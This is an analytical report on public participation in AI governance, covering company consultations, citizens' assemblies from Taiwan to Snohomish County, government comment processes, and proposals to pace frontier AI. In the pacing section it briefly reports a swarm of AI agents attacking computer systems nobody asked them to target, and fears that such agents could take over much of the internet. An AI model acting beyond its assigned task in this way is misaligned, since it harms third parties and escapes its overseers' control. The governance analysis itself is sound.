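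Claude also sorted the answers into categories, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The most common hope, for 19% of people, was to do better work by handing routine tasks to AI. Many who first talked about productivity said, when Claude asked why, that they wanted more time with their families. The most common worry was that AI is unreliable (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%). The same person often had both hopes and worries. For example, an Israeli lawyer saved time by using AI to review contracts but was afraid of losing the ability to read them unaided.

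This is a rich collection of Claude users' views, but its title implies a broader scope. People who avoid AI had no account, and people who had given up on Claude were unlikely to reply. Britain's GM debate had a self-selection bias in the opposite direction. The interviews also involved no deliberation, since nobody heard evidence or met anyone who disagreed.

Anthropic asked interviewees a magic-wand question about what AI could do for them, which was a good way to learn about their hopes but not about the limits they would accept. Anthropic did not tie any decision to the answers.

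### The 2026 constitution

On 21 January 2026, between the interviews and the publication of their results, Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists as its authors Askell, Carlsmith, three other people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. It also includes thanks to outside reviewers, of whom Willison (2026) counted fifteen by name, including two Catholic clergy.

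Landemore objects that Anthropic showed in 2023 that the public could help write such a text, but did not ask it to help with the new constitution. Anthropic could reply that the public wrote short, separate principles, whereas the new constitution is a long explanation of the values Claude should have, which a thousand people cannot easily draft together. But people can comment on a draft or settle its most disputed points.

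### Who sets the question

Nearly all the main questions in these exercises were about how a product should behave once people were using it, and none was about whether or when a company should release one. In Anthropic's exercise, the moderators enforced this limit. They removed one participant's proposal to keep AI away from people with a criminal record, which is a condition on deployment.

The limit has practical reasons. People can judge a chatbot's answer from an example, and a company can act on their judgment by changing the model. A decision to release a new model depends on safety tests that may be confidential and on plans that a company wants to keep from its rivals. But the public could discuss the terms of release without seeing any confidential information. A panel could consider what evidence of safety a company should have to produce, or whether a new feature should reach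 adults some months before teenagers.

The organiser can also influence the answer by setting the question. Meta's participants could choose what to ask the experts, but they were given the 56 proposals ready-made. OpenAI chose the requests that people saw. An independent steering board, like the one in Britain's GM debate, would be a useful check on this influence.

Companies can also ignore what the public tells them. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) warns of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people for show, and points out that no formal democratic oversight shaped Claude's constitution or its equivalents at other companies. A charge of participation washing is hard to sustain against OpenAI's and Anthropic's work on model rules, because both companies presented it as an experiment, published their data and admitted many of its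 faults. A fairer criticism is that they have learned how to consult the public but have not committed to doing so when it matters.

The main arguments for having AI companies consult the public are speed and reach. By Landemore's figures, ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Google's Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly as many. No government has ever had direct contact with so many people at once. Landemore wants the companies to use this reach to hold a worldwide consultation, but concedes that its results would have limited legitimacy.

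The companies' reach matters less than it appears to, however, because a random sample of about 1,000 people is as accurate for a population of a billion as for one of a million, and a government can recruit one by post. The companies used samples of roughly that size for most of their work. Their main advantage is that they can apply the results. OpenAI can rewrite a rule in its Model Spec within months, whereas Taiwan took four years to settle its rules for Uber.

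That advantage is useful to the public only if the company says in advance what it will do with the answers, though it need not promise to follow them. An AI company could easily promise to reply point by point to the recommendations of any forum it has paid for, as Taiwan's government does for large petitions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has raised the possibility of democratic institutions shaping AI constitutions but, according to Frazier, doubts that today's legislatures have the capacity for such technical work. Frazier largely shares this doubt about Congress and thinks new institutions will be needed.

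## Citizens' assemblies and government consultations on AI, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have mostly asked the public how chatbots should behave. Governments, universities and non-profits have put broader questions about AI to panels chosen by lottery, and some governments have also invited comments from anyone. The table lists six panels that met between 2023 and 2026.

| Panel | Convener | Members and time | Main question | Result | Official commitment or action |
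|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | Connected by Data, a campaign group | 11, about a week | What should happen next with AI? | Recommendations to government and industry | No promise to respond |
| Belgium, 2024 | Foreign ministry | 60, three weekends | What should the EU do about AI? | Report to the government | Received as the EU was completing its AI Act |
| Taiwan, 2024 | Digital ministry | About 450, one day online | How should platforms deal with fraud and false information? | Support for new duties on platforms | Fraud law within four months |
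| Ireland, 2024 | IPPOSI, an alliance of patient groups, scientists and companies | 24, several sessions | How should health services use AI? | Published verdict | No promise to respond |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | EPFL AI Center and University of Geneva | 40, four days | Members chose the issues | 20 proposals | No promise to respond |
| Snohomish County, Washington, 2026 | Civic Genius, a non-profit, with the county council's support | 29, three weekends | How should the county use AI, if at all? | 35 recommendations | Council promised to consider them |

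### The first four panels

In November 2023 the British government invited about 100 politicians, executives and researchers to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The People's Panel on AI met in London the same week but had no part in the summit. Its members attended public events about AI, questioned speakers and wrote recommendations, including one for a global AI body with citizens on it. The panel was very well timed, but it had no mandate and only 11 members. If one person in ten holds a view, a random group of 11 has a 31% chance of including none of the people who hold it.

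Belgium's foreign ministry convened a panel of 60 people while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the EU Council, which gave the panel a route to other European governments. But negotiators had agreed on the content of the AI Act in December 2023, before the panel first met in February 2024. The European Parliament approved the Act in March, before the panel had finished. It was too late for the panel to change the Act's requirements, though it could still influence how governments enforced them.

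Taiwan came closest to turning a panel's advice into law. In March 2024 the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 people, then chose about 450 volunteers to match the population. They met online in groups of about ten, using Stanford software like that used in Meta's forums. Fraud was an urgent subject because criminals were advertising fake investments with forged videos of celebrities. Participants supported making large platforms check who was paying for advertisements. In July the legislature passed a fraud law that requires this, and the ministry fined Meta under it in 2025.

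Taiwan's panel was well timed because it met while the government was still preparing its bill. Evidence of broad public support may have made it easier for ministers to resist objections from the platforms. The panel probably did not give them the idea for the bill, since Taiwan had already tightened the rules for online investment advertisements in 2023.

The Irish jury had a narrower subject than the other three, which is an advantage for a small panel. A health service can change how it buys and uses AI without a new law. But an alliance outside government convened the jury, so the health authorities could ignore its verdict.

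### French-speaking Switzerland

The Swiss members could raise any issue. On the first weekend, they heard from experts and voted on which problems mattered most, which left eight groups of issues. On the second weekend, they reduced these to five and split into five working groups of about eight people, each drafting proposals on one of them. The full panel then edited the wording on a large screen and settled disagreements by vote.

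The members asked for a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit how companies and individuals use it, and a label certifying human-made works. They wanted authors to be able to forbid AI use of their work. They also wanted more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre groups, because they feared an "all-AI" world in which people met less often. In their preamble, they called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on AI systems that make decisions by themselves.

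Some of the panel's proposals are too vague to test. Almost any document could count as the national AI strategy it wanted. A proposal to tax providers whose AI causes lasting job losses is much more specific, but it leaves the hardest part to a tax office, which would have to decide whether a job disappeared because of AI or because the employer was losing customers. The provider would also often be a foreign company. The panel had one day to draft and approve all its proposals, so it could not have settled such details.

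The panel's priorities differed from those in the survey of 734 people that preceded it. Respondents could choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Protecting privacy received 36% of all choices, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI 21%, and preventing unemployment and supporting workers 9%. The panel made work one of its five issues but addressed uncontrolled AI mainly in the preamble. The published results do not show whether members changed their minds after discussing how AI could affect their jobs or whether the volunteers cared more about work from the start.

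The panel's information came largely from its host. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory talk on the first day and spoke again on the second. The center also helped pay for the panel. One proposal calls for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL among the possible recipients.

This does not prove that the host steered the members. In the survey, 57% of respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies, so the panel might have supported the funding anyway. The EPFL AI Center reports that members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 in a final questionnaire. But members cannot easily judge what they would have learned from speakers who were not invited. Their opinion of AI also became more favourable over the four days, a change that would be easier to interpret if an independent group had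 chosen the speakers.

The Swiss panel was better timed than Belgium's. In February 2025 the Swiss government had decided to prepare a bill by the end of 2026 to implement a Council of Europe treaty on AI, so the panel met while officials could still use its advice. But the officials had not asked for the advice and had no duty to respond to it.

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures in 18 months. A panel's members could in principle put a proposal to voters this way, but none of the six panels led to a popular vote on AI.

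### Snohomish County

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, took up a question about AI that it had the power to decide. In 2025 the broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS used public records to show that officials in nearby cities had used ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. After reading the stories, Nate Nehring, a county councillor, sponsored a resolution supporting a civic assembly, the usual American name for a citizens' assembly.

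The council passed the resolution that summer and agreed to formally receive the recommendations, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. This gave the assembly a stronger mandate than the Swiss panel had, but did not commit the council to adopting the recommendations.

Civic Genius, which ran the assembly, sent letters to 15,000 addresses and chose members to match the county's population. It paid each member $500 and provided childcare, which helps people who could not otherwise spare three weekends. The National Civic League says 40 residents began work in May, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes an assembly of 29. If 11 people dropped out, the final group may have been less representative than the one the organisers selected.

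The members soon learned that the county already used many AI tools, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, cameras that read number plates, and software that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. One member asked why they were there if the county had already started. It was too late to advise on whether to buy these tools, but a county can cancel a contract or attach conditions when it renews one. Councillor Jared Mead said that most elected officials, himself included, had little idea how government was using AI.

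On the second weekend, members acted out invented scenes. In one, a caller reported a heart attack to an AI telephone system that failed to recognize how serious it was. The scene was a memorable way to explore a risk, but people still answer emergency calls in Snohomish County. A scene about the software the county actually used would have been fairer and more useful.

No county employee spoke to the assembly. The county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, although Nehring had suggested sending people from the IT department. The assembly heard from academics, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway, but members could not question the staff for whom they were writing rules. The organisers could have invited county staff to answer factual questions without joining the discussion, as experts do at Danish consensus conferences.

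### What the Snohomish members agreed on

A recommendation needed 80% support to pass, in an anonymous vote by phone. The 35 that passed included these:

- Humans always make the final decisions.
- Staff disclose when they have used AI to answer a resident's email.
- The county tells residents whenever they are dealing with an AI communication system.
- Residents have legal recourse if the county leaks their data.
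- A new "human oversight board" of technical experts, residents and county employees watches over the county's use of AI.

The oversight board is probably the most important, because the county will keep buying tools that the assembly never discussed. One member, Mhindra Lukka, wanted the board to classify each system by risk and plan its audits. Classifying systems by risk would also help with a dispute over how accurate AI has to be. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred a limit closer to 5%. A single limit for every tool makes little sense, since a mistake in a training video matters much less than one in an emergency call.

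Members also argued about whether employees should be allowed to use AI for emails at all. They disagreed most sharply about jobs. A recommendation that the county use AI to help employees, but not to replace whole departments or types of job, received 79% of the vote and failed. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the 24 needed.

One person's vote is a poor reason to treat the question as settled. The 80% rule protects minorities in the assembly, but it also tends to remove the most contested questions, as the consensus scores did in Anthropic's public constitution. The organisers reduced this problem by including proposals with between 50% and 80% support in the final report, under the label "broad support". The council can therefore see that most members wanted some protection for jobs, and take responsibility for deciding how much.

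Some members found the question too narrow. Jessica Rhodes, who worked at an elementary school, wanted more time on the environmental effects of data centres and said facilitators kept steering the group back to the county's own use of AI. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to include them as an appendix. The facilitators had a reasonable case for limiting the discussion, because an assembly that discusses everything may end up with proposals as general as some of the Swiss ones. But data centres were also relevant to the county, which has power over where companies build them.

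In late June the council used that power to pause data centre development for at least six months while it worked out permanent rules, according to Richmond's *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium* (2026). The assembly did not present its report until 8 July, so the council acted most quickly on a subject that the organisers had largely kept out of the discussion.

It is less clear what the council will do with the 35 recommendations. Mead expected that the council could not adopt all of them and would amend those it did adopt, but he would consider it "a disappointment" if it just filed them away, according to Sanford's *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (2026). In July the council recognised the assembly's work, according to Richmond's *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (2026). This recognition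 does not bind the county. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, which advertised a discussion of the assembly in November, gives the number of recommendations that passed but mentions no resulting law.

The assembly is more likely to have influence than most of the others because the council can act on much of its advice without waiting for a national government. Still, a promise to answer each recommendation by a fixed date would have made any later inaction much easier to see.

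### Open consultations in three countries

Governments have more often asked for written comments. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three such consultations. The United States asked about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that other people can run and modify them. Colombia asked about a national roadmap for ethical AI, and Australia asked how to make AI safe and responsible. The rates per million use approximate national populations.

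| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation opened | February 2024 | January 2024 | June 2023 |
| Time to comment | Five weeks | Just over a week | Two months |
| Written responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Responses per million people | About 1 | About 1.4 | About 19 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academia (58%) | Individuals (36%) |
| Time from closing to published response or final text | About four months | Six days | Over five months |

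The consultation formats discouraged ordinary people from replying. The American notice had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call for comments. One respondent complained that the draft was hard to find.

Australia made more effort, holding a virtual town hall with 345 participants and 11 smaller meetings with 204 in total. During the consultation, an inquiry published its report on Robodebt, a government scheme that had unlawfully used automation to demand money from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made people more willing to comment.

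The researchers conclude that all three governments informed and consulted people and acknowledged their comments, but that none was really responsive. The clearest evidence comes from Colombia, where the ministry told them that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and used them to improve the roadmap. But the final text appeared six days after the consultation closed, kept the draft's structure and content, and did not identify any changes made because of the comments.

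The American case is harder to judge. An official said the government had "listened to concerns", but Aaronson and Moreno found that the final report did not show how the comments had influenced it. The report advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being. Many anonymous commenters had strongly supported open models, so they got much of what they wanted, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to their comments.

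Australia did better than the overall verdict suggests. Its government published a response that summarised public comments and linked people's concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards. In September 2024 it proposed ten mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, but it dropped them in its national AI plan of December 2025 and relied mainly on existing laws. An assessment of uptake would therefore have been more favourable in 2024 than in 2026.

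Aaronson and Moreno make eight recommendations, including better teaching about AI, regular online town halls and publicity campaigns with celebrities and other trusted people. These might bring in more comments but would not make them representative. Britain's GM debate drew more than a hundred times as many forms as there were American responses, and the forms still gave a distorted picture because people chose whether to fill them in.

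Open consultations are better for finding problems than for measuring opinion. If a draft rule would accidentally ban a useful medical tool, one person who understands why is enough to alert officials. Officials should therefore publish the main objections and explain what they changed, or why they changed nothing. They also need time to do this, and Colombia's timetable did not allow it.

### Calls for national assemblies

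Irish members of parliament have twice asked for a national assembly on AI. A joint committee of the two houses held hearings from June to November 2025 and published its first interim report in December. The report's 85 recommendations included an assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology that would provide "democratic input on AI policy and ethics", according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. The lower house, the Dáil, had a motion on the report on its agenda on 26 February 2026 (Oireachtas, 2026).

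The committee repeated the call in a second report in June. Its vice-chair, James Geoghegan, argued that AI would affect every part of the economy and that earlier assemblies had helped Ireland deal with difficult national issues, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He also cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could affect up to 40% of Irish jobs.

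The government chose other measures. In October 2026 the prime minister, Micheál Martin, planned a Cabinet committee on the regulation and effects of AI, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026). The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026) reports that Martin then announced a forum on AI in the workplace and urged critics to focus on the positives. A Cabinet committee consists of ministers, and the forum covers only part of what the parliamentary committee had proposed.

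Geoghegan's party, Fine Gael, is in the governing coalition, yet he was still proposing an assembly in November, according to The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026). Irish citizens' assemblies normally need a resolution of parliament, which sets the question and gives them an official mandate, so a committee's recommendation is not enough to create one.

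The question for an Irish assembly on AI would need care because the EU has already decided many of the main rules. The government's AI bill is meant to give "full effect in Ireland" to the EU's AI Act by setting up national bodies to enforce it, according to The Anglo-Celt's *Government introduces AI Bill*. An Irish assembly that voted to rewrite the Act could only ask ministers to argue for changes in Brussels, whereas Ireland's assembly on abortion dealt with a law that Irish voters and legislators could change themselves. An AI assembly could have much more influence on matters that Ireland controls, such as how schools use AI, what public services may delegate to it, and how to support people who lose their jobs.

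In Britain, a report from the University of Edinburgh recommends a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. The report came out of what its organisers called a stakeholder assembly, a one-day meeting of 99 people from government, the National Health Service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. Unlike a mini-public, the meeting brought together people from organisations with an interest in the subject, so its recommendation is not good evidence that the British public wants a standing assembly.

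The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* cites a 2025 survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions on AI. An assembly with 100 members at a time would seat only about one adult in half a million, so it would not directly give most of them a say. Everyone else would have to trust people like themselves to represent them, which is more likely if the government visibly acts on what the members say.

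The best argument for a standing assembly is that it could take up a new use of AI while officials were still considering it, whereas organisers usually need months to recruit a one-off panel. Its members could also return to earlier advice once there was evidence of how it had worked. But a standing assembly needs reliable funding, and it must replace its members regularly, as Cambridge found with its Biohazards Committee.

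## Proposals to let the public decide on the deployment and pace of AI, 2023 to 2026

The citizens' panels on AI mostly discussed systems that companies had already released. A separate debate about how fast companies should build more powerful ones began in March 2023 with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The signatories asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major company paused. They wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", but they left the work to be done during the pause to companies, outside experts and policymakers.

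Three months later, Landemore, Sorota and Tang argued in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023) that people chosen by lottery should have a role in governing AI. Most of the detailed proposals date from 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies had themselves begun to ask for limits.

### Who would set the pace

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments regulate the most capable models somewhat as they regulate aircraft. Outside testers would check each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release only if it found these risks unacceptable. Amodei cited the Collingridge dilemma to explain why Anthropic had previously asked for little more than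 transparency. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take.

Amodei went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
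2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step. According to Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same pledge about evaluators. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right."

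Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make models safe without halting progress. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. That may be true of laboratory research, but governments could also have used the time. Europe's standards bodies, for example, were still missing deadlines in 2025.

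The second step, which Amodei calls "democratic coordination", is an agreement among companies based in democracies. None of the three steps lets ordinary people decide anything, although he writes that society must have a say and that a slower pace would allow time for public deliberation.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry shape its own supervision. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them. He predicts that an evaluator who has a desk at Anthropic and earns a fifth of what its employees earn will eventually apply for a job there. He expects the relationship to be closer to the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, than to bank supervision.

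Karpf is right that a company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily, as social media researchers discovered. He is less fair in saying that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, since the June plan would let the government block Anthropic's own models. Amodei also proposed laws requiring evaluators and speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), though he still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

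President Trump has rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". Most Americans seem to disagree. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Differences in wording may explain much of that range. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 63% favoured a pause in both AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. Someone worried mainly about a local data centre could have said yes, so the poll is a poor measure of support for stopping research.

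### Three tiers of consultation

Landemore has proposed a worldwide process in three tiers that would start quickly and improve as time allowed.

The first tier would take months. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would then draft a short statement that most people could accept. The results could also show where regions disagree. Landemore suggests that Westerners might stress individual privacy, while people in Africa and India might care more about development and control of their own data.

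In the second tier, people would discuss the draft with each other online, helped by AI facilitators, and could replace parts of it. The third tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible. Their conclusions would go to a global citizens' assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations. This assembly could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

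In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Nathan Gardels identifies Engaged California as a working example of the second tier. Californians are using the platform, which the state government runs, to discuss how AI affects work.

Landemore admits that the first tier has serious weaknesses. *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed. A draft by such a model could misrepresent much of the world. Several models could debate the draft and leave a record of their disagreements, but a handful of companies would still control all the models.

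The order of the tiers is also a problem, because the companies' own software writes the first draft, which influences all later discussion. Landemore expects the slower tiers to correct the draft if there is time. But the companies could pay for the cheap first tier, announce the result as the public's view, and leave the later tiers to governments that never agreed to fund them.

The final text would have about as much force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite but no court enforces directly. Landemore hopes that states that refuse to take part would lose access to joint safety research or supplies of chips. That might work against a small country, but hardly against the United States, where most of the leading developers and chip designers are based.

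### The race as a stag hunt

In their September essay, Landemore and Tang explain why the companies cannot simply agree to slow down. American developers are racing each other while the United States races China, and companies and officials use the race with China to argue against binding rules for the race among American developers.

Landemore and Tang compare both races to the stag hunt, a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them could leave to catch a hare. They would all rather have a share of the stag, and a hunter leaves only out of fear that someone else will leave first.

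Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to slow down. The table uses invented numbers for the value of each outcome to A, and B faces the same choice.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4 | 0 |
| **A races** | 3 | 2 |

A does better by slowing down if it is sure that B will slow down (4 against 3), and by racing if it is sure that B will race (2 against 0). When A is unsure, the choice depends on p, the chance that B will slow down. Slowing down is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so slowing down is better only if p is more than two thirds. A might therefore race even if it thinks B will probably slow down, and even though both would prefer to slow down together.

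Inspections can help by making A more confident in B. They also limit the harm if A trusts B wrongly, because A can find out early that B is cheating and start racing again before it falls far behind. If this raised A's worst result from 0 to 1, slowing down would be worthwhile whenever p was above one half.

Agreement is harder with more developers. If there are six, and any one of them can spoil the slowdown, A needs all five rivals to keep their word. If A thinks each is 90% likely to do so, and their choices are independent, the chance that all five will is only 59% (0.9⁵). For that chance to reach two thirds, A would have to be more than 92% sure of each rival.

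Assurance stops working when the lead is too valuable. Suppose being ahead is worth 5 to A, or 0 if the race ends in disaster. If A thinks the chance of disaster is 40%, the lead is worth 3, as in the table. If A thinks the chance is 10%, the lead is worth 4.5, more than the 4 from slowing down together, so A will race even if it completely trusts B. With these numbers, that happens whenever A thinks the chance of disaster is below 20%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Since A's problem is no longer a lack of trust, the remedy is a penalty for racing.

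Landemore and Tang assume that everyone would prefer a shared slowdown to a temporary lead, but many people dispute this. Trump's remark about winning suggests that he values the lead more. A government that thinks disaster is unlikely has no reason to call in a witness, though new scientific evidence of danger might change its mind.

Landemore and Tang say that assuring players who do prefer a shared slowdown requires both verification and a witness whom every side believes. They doubt that evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, could reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

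Members of such an assembly would have to rely on technical inspectors to detect secret training runs. They would be more useful in disputes that inspections cannot settle, such as where to set a risk threshold or whether the inspectors are treating both sides equally. But China's government would have to let randomly chosen citizens take part, and everyone else would have to believe that those citizens could speak freely.

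### A council for AI constitutions

Frazier has proposed an American body that would need no treaty, the People's AI Constitution Council. It would choose among constitutions, the documents that set out how AI models should behave. Its 100 members, randomly selected from across the country, would serve for two years after a three-month briefing.

The council would select three constitutions from candidates submitted by developers, universities, non-profits or anyone who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency, would analyse the candidates and evaluate how models trained on each one performed. If AI's abilities changed, CAISI would ask the council to reconsider its selection. Federal agencies could buy only models that followed one of the three constitutions, but companies could still sell other models to everyone else.

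The plan gives lay people a manageable task and a way to enforce their choice, since few companies would want to lose federal contracts. But the government can also use contracts to weaken safeguards. One Project, a non-profit that campaigns for economic democracy, notes in *How to Make AI Serve the Public* that the US Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to remove its guardrails. So Congress would have to write the council's powers into law, or a president could ignore its choices.

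The council would also have no say over the pace of AI. A developer could adopt an approved constitution and still release a model that was too dangerous, so Frazier's plan would complement the safety tests that Amodei wants.

### A global assembly and the United Nations

One Project, co-founded by Justin Rosenstein, who helped create Facebook's Like button, proposes a much larger plan called the Global AI Assembly (GAIA). Citizens' assemblies would set goals and limits for AI, and a body of experts answerable to them would turn these into technical standards. Governments would enforce the standards through existing laws, public shareholdings in AI companies and controls on advanced chips.

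GAIA is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The comparison is useful for GAIA's technical body, but states govern the nuclear agency, and they took four years to found it after President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953. One Project would also have the public hold controlling stakes in large AI companies and share the wealth they produce. A government that wanted strict safety tests might reject GAIA because of these other aims.

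One Project argues that GAIA could work without China because a few democratic states control the supply of advanced chips. This is a reasonable answer if the purpose is to restrain developers who depend on those chips, but a poor one to the stag hunt, where everyone has to cooperate. Beijing would also see an institution that relied on the democracies' chip controls as a tool of its rivals, so the institution could hardly serve as the neutral witness that Landemore and Tang want.

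Connected by Data, which organised Britain's People's Panel on AI, has taken a more gradual approach. It helped to outline five options for involving citizens worldwide:

- ask citizens to review the conclusions of AI summits and scientific reports
- hold an independent global assembly on AI
- organise a series of local dialogues in many countries
- collect views from large numbers of people with software
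- add AI to deliberations already planned on other subjects

Reviewing summits and reports seems the most practical because members would have a definite text to discuss and officials waiting to hear from them.

Connected by Data is now also interim secretariat for the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. About thirty organisations support it. The campaign launched a white paper around the UN's meetings in Geneva in July 2026 and later that month published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum in which all 193 UN members have a seat. The dialogue cannot make binding rules, so citizens would be advising an advisory body, though they might learn which governments were willing to respond to them.

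### Reports from the public after release

People can also influence deployment after a product reaches them. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. Doctors use it to report suspected side effects of medicines, and patients have also been able to report them since 2005. Regulators look for patterns in the reports and can add a warning or withdraw a drug.

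California's SB 53 requires a state office to accept reports of critical AI safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. But the law mainly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. A parent's report that a chatbot had become unusually flattering would not qualify, although many such reports in one week could reveal a faulty update.

Reports from the public have the same self-selection bias as the forms in Britain's GM debate, so regulators would also need the power to demand the company's data and test the model themselves. If they had that power, a reporting scheme would let them discover mistakes sooner, as Collingridge wanted.

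### Speed and expertise

Amodei feared in September that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. An assembly might not finish its work by then. One Project replies that an assembly can produce policy in weeks, faster than most legislatures. Snohomish County's experience seems to support this, since its assembly approved 35 recommendations over three weekends, according to New America. But almost a year passed between the county council's resolution and the final report. DemocracyNext suggests in *AI governance* that deliberation may be a way to intentionally slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate and safe. That is a good argument for using deliberation to decide when to release a new model, but not for using it during a cyberattack.

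The August 2026 essay *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* considers four tasks that a government might give to an assembly and offers a sensible way to divide the work.

| Task | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Decide what society values and how much risk it will accept | An assembly |
| Find out what caused a technical incident | Experts |
| Respond to an emergency | Officials, within limits an assembly has helped to set in advance |
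| Judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately | An assembly |

Under this arrangement, an assembly could let officials switch off a dangerous model for up to 30 days without a court order, but require them to publish their reasons afterward. If an incident occurred a year later, officials could act within minutes. The assembly, or a new one, would later judge whether they had respected the limit.

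This also answers much of the objection that lay people lack expertise. The Cambridge review board set conditions for gene-splicing research without designing the experiments. But values and technical facts are harder to separate than the table suggests. Members cannot judge whether a 1% risk of a serious accident is acceptable without knowing what experts mean by "serious" and how they arrived at 1%. If the experts disagree, members need to hear both sides.

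### Control by the organisers

Members depend on organisers for the question, the speakers and often the summaries. In Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would prepare the council's training materials, and developers would supply many of the constitutions. The 100,000-signature route is a useful check because it lets outsiders add an option that neither the government nor the companies wanted.

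AI could make this problem worse. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. This objection applies most strongly to Landemore's first tier, in which AI would interview people and draft their conclusions, and hardly at all to an assembly that meets in person, calls its own witnesses and writes its own report.

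Published materials and an independent board would limit the organisers' influence but not remove it. But whoever sets the agenda and prepares the briefings also influences parliamentary committees and expert commissions.

### The mandate in Ireland and France

A more basic objection is that voters already elect people to make these decisions. Assembly members are not elected, so voters cannot remove them. Frazier answers that Congress is slow and widely distrusted, and that it had passed no law in response to the cybersecurity dangers that Anthropic's Mythos model revealed in 2026. But a Congress too divided to pass a law can also ignore an assembly.

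Parliaments can avoid the conflict by commissioning the assembly and keeping the final decision for themselves or the voters. Two well-known assemblies show that the terms of the commission matter a great deal.

| | Ireland: abortion | France: climate |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 99 and a judge as chair | 150 |
| Meetings | Five weekends, 2016–17 | Seven sessions, 2019–20 |
| Question | What to do about the constitution's near-total ban | How to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice |
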